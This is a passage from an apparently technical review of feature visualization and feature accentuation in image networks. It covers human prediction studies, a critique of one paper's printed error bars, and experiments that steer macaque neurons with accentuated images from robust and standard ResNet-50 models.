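| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both functions have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so a visualization could show the same two points for both. At x = 0.5, one function is 0 and the other is 1, so any single guess of the value there is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Tilting the flat stretches slightly would make each extreme unique and leave almost the same gap, so the example doesn't depend on them being flat.

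The theorem describes the worst case, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often trained networks contain such misleading units. The theorem is also compatible with experiments in which people used visualizations to predict activations better than chance. Their guesses can be accurate for the units in the experiment, but people cannot tell from the visualizations alone whether the next unit's visualizations will be as reliable.

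The theorem does not apply directly to accentuation, because it concerns the highest and lowest activations over all possible images, while accentuation looks for a higher activation near one photograph. Geirhos and colleagues note that their reasoning extends to several local maxima, since two simple functions can share five or ten of them and still behave differently even quite close to them. It seems safe to infer that this applies to accentuation too. A few seed images and their accentuations give a unit's activation at only a few points, and many different functions have the same values at those points.

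How much this matters depends on what the viewer wants to conclude. A claim about one photograph and its close surroundings needs fewer assumptions than a claim about the whole unit. If the activation can change by at most L per unit of distance, then any image within a distance r of the photograph has an activation within L × r of the photograph's. This guarantee is useful when L and r are both small. But L can be very large for ordinary networks, as adversarial examples show, so even the local claim assumes that the activation doesn't change sharply between the photograph and its accentuation.

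Claims about the whole unit are much less secure. For example, one InceptionV1 unit responds to both cat faces and car bodies. Five accentuated photographs of cats might each correctly show why the unit responded to that cat, but they would give a viewer no reason to suspect that it also responds to cars.

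## Do accentuated images predict what people and neurons do?

Someone who understands why a unit responded to one photograph should be able to predict its response to similar ones. *Feature Accentuation* reports one experiment that tests this on people. The experiment uses hidden units of InceptionV1, which have no class names that would reveal the answer.

### Choosing between two crops

Hamblin and colleagues randomly picked 50 units of mixed4e, a middle layer, and recorded their activations across the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. They cropped the photographs to the area that mainly influences an activation at one position. For each unit they then selected four crops, all from different photographs:

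1. The dataset example is the crop with the highest activation.
2. The seed image is the crop that needs explaining. It comes from the 1,000 highest activations, and among these it is the one least similar to the dataset example.
3. The wrong answer is the crop most similar to the seed image among those that do not activate the unit at all.
4. The right answer is the crop with the highest activation among those about as similar to the seed image as the wrong answer is.

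The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if the channels of mixed4e activate in the same proportions for both crops. The two answers are about equally similar to the seed image, so picking the more similar one should not help, at least where the network's measure of similarity matches human judgment.

The researchers recruited participants online and showed one group an accentuation of the seed image, another the dataset example, and a third no explanation. The participants then judged which of the two answer crops activates the unit more.

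| Explanation | Correct answers | Printed standard error (points) | Units for which it worked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 5.05 | 17 |
| Dataset example | 55.9% | 5.04 | 14 |
| Accentuation | 58.4% | 4.98 | 22 |

On a 50-question test, these averages amount to about 25, 28 and 29 correct answers. The counts in the last column add up to 53, presumably because of ties. The paper gives a p-value of .021 for the advantage of accentuations.

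The researchers chose every seed image to be unlike the one dataset example that participants saw. This suits the paper's purpose, since accentuation is meant for photographs that activate a unit for an unusual reason, which the unit's best-known example may not reveal. But it also weakens the baseline. Borowski and colleagues had shown their participants nine examples, and a set of nine would more often include one close to the seed image. A stricter baseline would be the strongly activating crop most similar to the seed image, which a program can find without optimization.

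No group saw ordinary feature visualizations, so the experiment cannot show that accentuations improve on them. Combining its results with those of earlier experiments does not show this either. People did better with dataset examples than with visualizations in the earlier experiments, and better with accentuations than with a dataset example in this one, but the earlier dataset examples were much better guides to the test photographs.

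### The error bars

The printed standard errors do not fit the p-value. The arithmetic that follows is not in the paper. If n people each answer one yes-or-no question and a share p of them are right, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

For p = 0.584 and n = 98, this formula gives 4.98 points, the error printed for accentuations. The other two printed errors also match, using the stated group sizes of 97 for dataset examples and 98 for no explanation. So the printed errors are the errors for a single question put to about 98 people, although the averages cover 50 questions.

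Taken at face value, errors of that size would make the 2.5-point lead of accentuations over dataset examples uninformative. The standard error of the difference would be about 7.1 points, so chance alone would produce a gap of at least 2.5 points about 70% of the time.

If each person answered all 50 questions, which seems feasible in a session of about five minutes, each group gave nearly 5,000 answers. The standard error would then shrink to about 0.7 points for each average and about 1.0 for the difference between them, so a lead of 2.5 points would have a p-value near .013. The published p-value of .021 is only slightly larger, as one would expect if some participants were better at the task than others. Most likely, the p-value is correct and the error column is wrong.

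Even so, such a p-value suggests only that another hundred participants would show the same lead on these 50 units. Whether the lead would hold for 50 other units depends on how much it varies from unit to unit. It seems to vary a lot, since having no explanation worked best for 17 of these 50. With a hypothetical standard deviation of 20 points across units, the standard error of the average lead would be 20/√50, or 2.8 points, which is more than the lead itself.

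The group sizes also sum to 293, while the paper gives a total of 298. Five people could hardly change the averages, but the discrepancy and the error column together suggest that nobody checked this part of the paper closely.

### VITAL's tests on people

Later work did test synthetic images against ordinary feature visualizations. VITAL, the 2025 method of Görgün and colleagues, starts from a random image and uses real ones as references, either 50 photographs of a class or the image patches that most activate a hidden unit. At several layers, it sorts each channel's activations for the generated image and for the references, and penalizes differences between values of the same rank. A picture that repeats a dog's eye thirty times produces too many high activations in some channels, so the penalty pushes it towards a realistic number of eyes. For hidden units, the method also weights each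 activation by its estimated relevance to the unit. Without this weighting, the picture for a beak detector could include grass, because grass appears behind many birds.

In the main user study, 58 people rated how well pictures fitted a class name, rated how well pictures for hidden units matched real images that activate those units, and described pictures in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The free descriptions are the most convincing evidence, because the question contained no clues to the answer. A text-comparison model scored how close each description came to the true class, and VITAL's median score was more than 0.2 higher than the other methods'. The ratings for hidden units are less informative, because VITAL builds its pictures to share the statistics of strongly activating images, and participants judged how well the pictures matched such images.

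A smaller study with 42 people came closer to testing whether the pictures help people predict a network's behavior. It used the task of Zimmermann and colleagues, in which participants judge how covering part of an image affects a unit. For nine hidden units of a ResNet50, participants were right in 95.2% of trials with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the ordinary Fourier method. The study's design implies 126 answers per method, so VITAL's lead over MACO is eight answers.

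The baselines in these studies were MACO, the Fourier method and, for classes only, an older method called DeepInversion. Accentuation was not tested, so the results can't be used to rank it against VITAL. The two methods also serve different purposes, since VITAL shows what a unit responds to in general rather than why it responds to a particular image. Görgün and colleagues did, however, group the reference images to make separate pictures for a channel that responds to both burritos and dogs' bodies. VITAL might also explain a single puzzling photograph if its reference images were chosen for their similarity to that photograph, and the two-crop task would be a natural way to compare it with accentuation.

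### From brain scans to neurons

Neuroscientists use features of a network to model the brain. They record how strongly a neuron fires in response to hundreds of photographs, run the same photographs through a network, and fit a weight to each unit so that the weighted sum fₗ(x) · w predicts the firing. The list of weights, w, is also a feature. If it captures what the neuron responds to, accentuating a photograph along w should raise the neuron's firing, and accentuating it along −w should lower it.

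In 2024, Prince and colleagues used existing brain scans of people to fit features to areas that respond mainly to faces or to scenes, then accentuated those features in a photograph of several people in a room. Accentuating the face area's feature exaggerated the faces, while accentuating a scene area's feature erased the people and strengthened the walls. They also altered 50 other photographs to target one person's brain areas, and these images raised or lowered the activity predicted by a model of a second person's brain.

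All of this activity was predicted, because nobody viewed the altered images in a scanner. The researchers call the agreement relatively unsurprising because the two people's fitted features were already correlated. They say the critical next step is to scan people while they look at the images.

In 2025 experiments, Prince and colleagues recorded neural responses from two macaques, in parts of the inferotemporal cortex (a late stage of visual processing) that respond to faces. They fitted features from two versions of the network ResNet-50, one standard and one adversarially robust, to the neural responses to 800 photographs. Both versions predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

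The researchers then chose the five most reliable recording sites. For each site and each network, they altered 10 seed images to produce 11 levels of predicted response, some below and some above that of the original photograph. They showed the monkey these images the next day. The table gives the mean correlation between intended and measured firing.

| | Robust ResNet-50 | Standard ResNet-50 |
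|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.855 | 0.470 |
| Second monkey | 0.711 | 0.308 |

In the first monkey, the intended levels account for roughly 73% of the variation in firing with the robust network and 22% with the standard one (the squared correlations). Five sites per animal is a small sample, but the difference between the networks is large compared with the spread between sites, and it appeared in both animals.

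A correlation does not show whether firing reached the intended level. The correlation would be perfect even if firing rose by only a fifth of the intended amount at every step. The result for the robust network therefore shows that firing rose and fell in roughly the intended order, but not that it was precisely controlled.

A wider study suggests that the pattern extends beyond ResNet-50. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes recordings from five macaques, in the inferotemporal cortex and two earlier visual areas, using features from ten networks. All the networks except AlexNet predicted responses to photographs about equally well, but only the adversarially robust ones, a ResNet and a vision transformer, consistently steered the neurons as intended, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. The full paper followed in 2026, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned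 categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) also summarizes it as showing stronger control with robust networks.

### Why the standard network steered neurons poorly

The standard network may rely on features that the neurons do not use. The accentuated images suggest this, since those from the robust ResNet-50 emphasized the contours of faces, while those from the standard one mostly changed textures such as hair and fur. The researchers also made "controversial" images, for which one network predicted strong firing and the other weak firing. Wang (2025) reports in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli* that firing fell when the standard network predicted a rise and the robust one a fall, and rose in the opposite case. Wang concludes that the two networks share the features essential for predicting responses to photographs, and that those unique to the standard network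 are "more spurious".

The other reading is that the standard network may well contain the right features, but its accentuations also include changes that affect only that network, much as adversarial examples do. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) found such changes in models of human brain scans. Changes too small for people to see could greatly shift a standard network's predicted response but often had little effect on the predictions of other networks, even equally accurate ones. Changes made with robust networks carried over better and looked meaningful. These tests compared models only with one another, so they do not show which changes would affect a brain.

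*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains how fitting the weights could produce such changes. Photographs vary much less in their finest detail than in their broad structure. A wrong weight on fine detail therefore hardly affects predictions for photographs, so the fitting procedure does little to correct it. Because accentuation moves the image along the weights themselves, it can add a lot of fine detail that photographs lack.

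A small invented example shows the effect. Suppose a neuron responds only to broad structure, which has a standard deviation of 1 across photographs, while fine detail has one of 0.1. A sound model gives the two quantities weights of 1 and 0, and a faulty model gives them 1 and 2. On photographs, the faulty model's predictions still correlate with the neuron's responses at 0.98. The models come apart on altered images:

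| Change in broad structure and fine detail | Sound model predicts | Faulty model predicts | Neuron's response changes by |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and 0 (accentuation with the sound model) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 and +2 (accentuation with the faulty model) | +1 | +5 | +1 |
| −1 and +1 (controversial image) | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The faulty model's accentuation produces a fifth of the change the model predicts, which random variation in firing can easily hide. Yet the same model correctly predicts the effect of the sound model's accentuation. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in real recordings, where some networks that steered neurons poorly could still predict which images from other networks would steer them well. They also found that the networks that failed tended to change fine detail, to which the neurons responded less.

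This evidence favors the second reading, since a network that lacked the neurons' features should also make poor predictions for other networks' images. But the two readings are hard to separate completely, because a misplaced weight on fine detail also makes the model use a feature that the neuron does not, and the theory is a simplified linear one. More data might help to tell them apart, because the theory predicts that the errors depend partly on how many photographs the model is fitted to. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), which also used a robust ResNet-50 to steer neurons in this part of the brain, fitted its model to more than 10,000 photographs instead of 800. If fitting a standard network to that many photographs made it much better at steering neurons, the problem would be the fitting rather than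 the network's features.

### What neurons can say about explanations

In the monkey experiments, the network serves as a hypothesis about the neuron, and accentuation produces images that can disprove it. Testing the network this way is different from explaining it to a person. If the standard ResNet-50 relies on fur, an accentuation that thickens the fur explains the network correctly. If the neuron doesn't respond to the change, that is evidence against the network as a model of the brain, not against the image.

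If the problem is changes that affect only the network, the images become doubtful as explanations. Part of the rise in activation would come from fine detail that a viewer barely sees, but the viewer would attribute the whole rise to the visible change. One could test this without monkey experiments by filtering the finest detail out of an accentuated image and measuring how much of the added activation remains.

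Success with neurons does not settle the question for people either, because the monkey experiments did not ask anyone to look at the accentuations and predict what the network or the neuron would do next. Robust networks can also classify images very differently from people. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. Each of the four classifiers predicted individual choices at about chance (48.6% to 51.3%) on images made to set it against another classifier. The majority view of the other participants predicted the same choices about 86% of the time.
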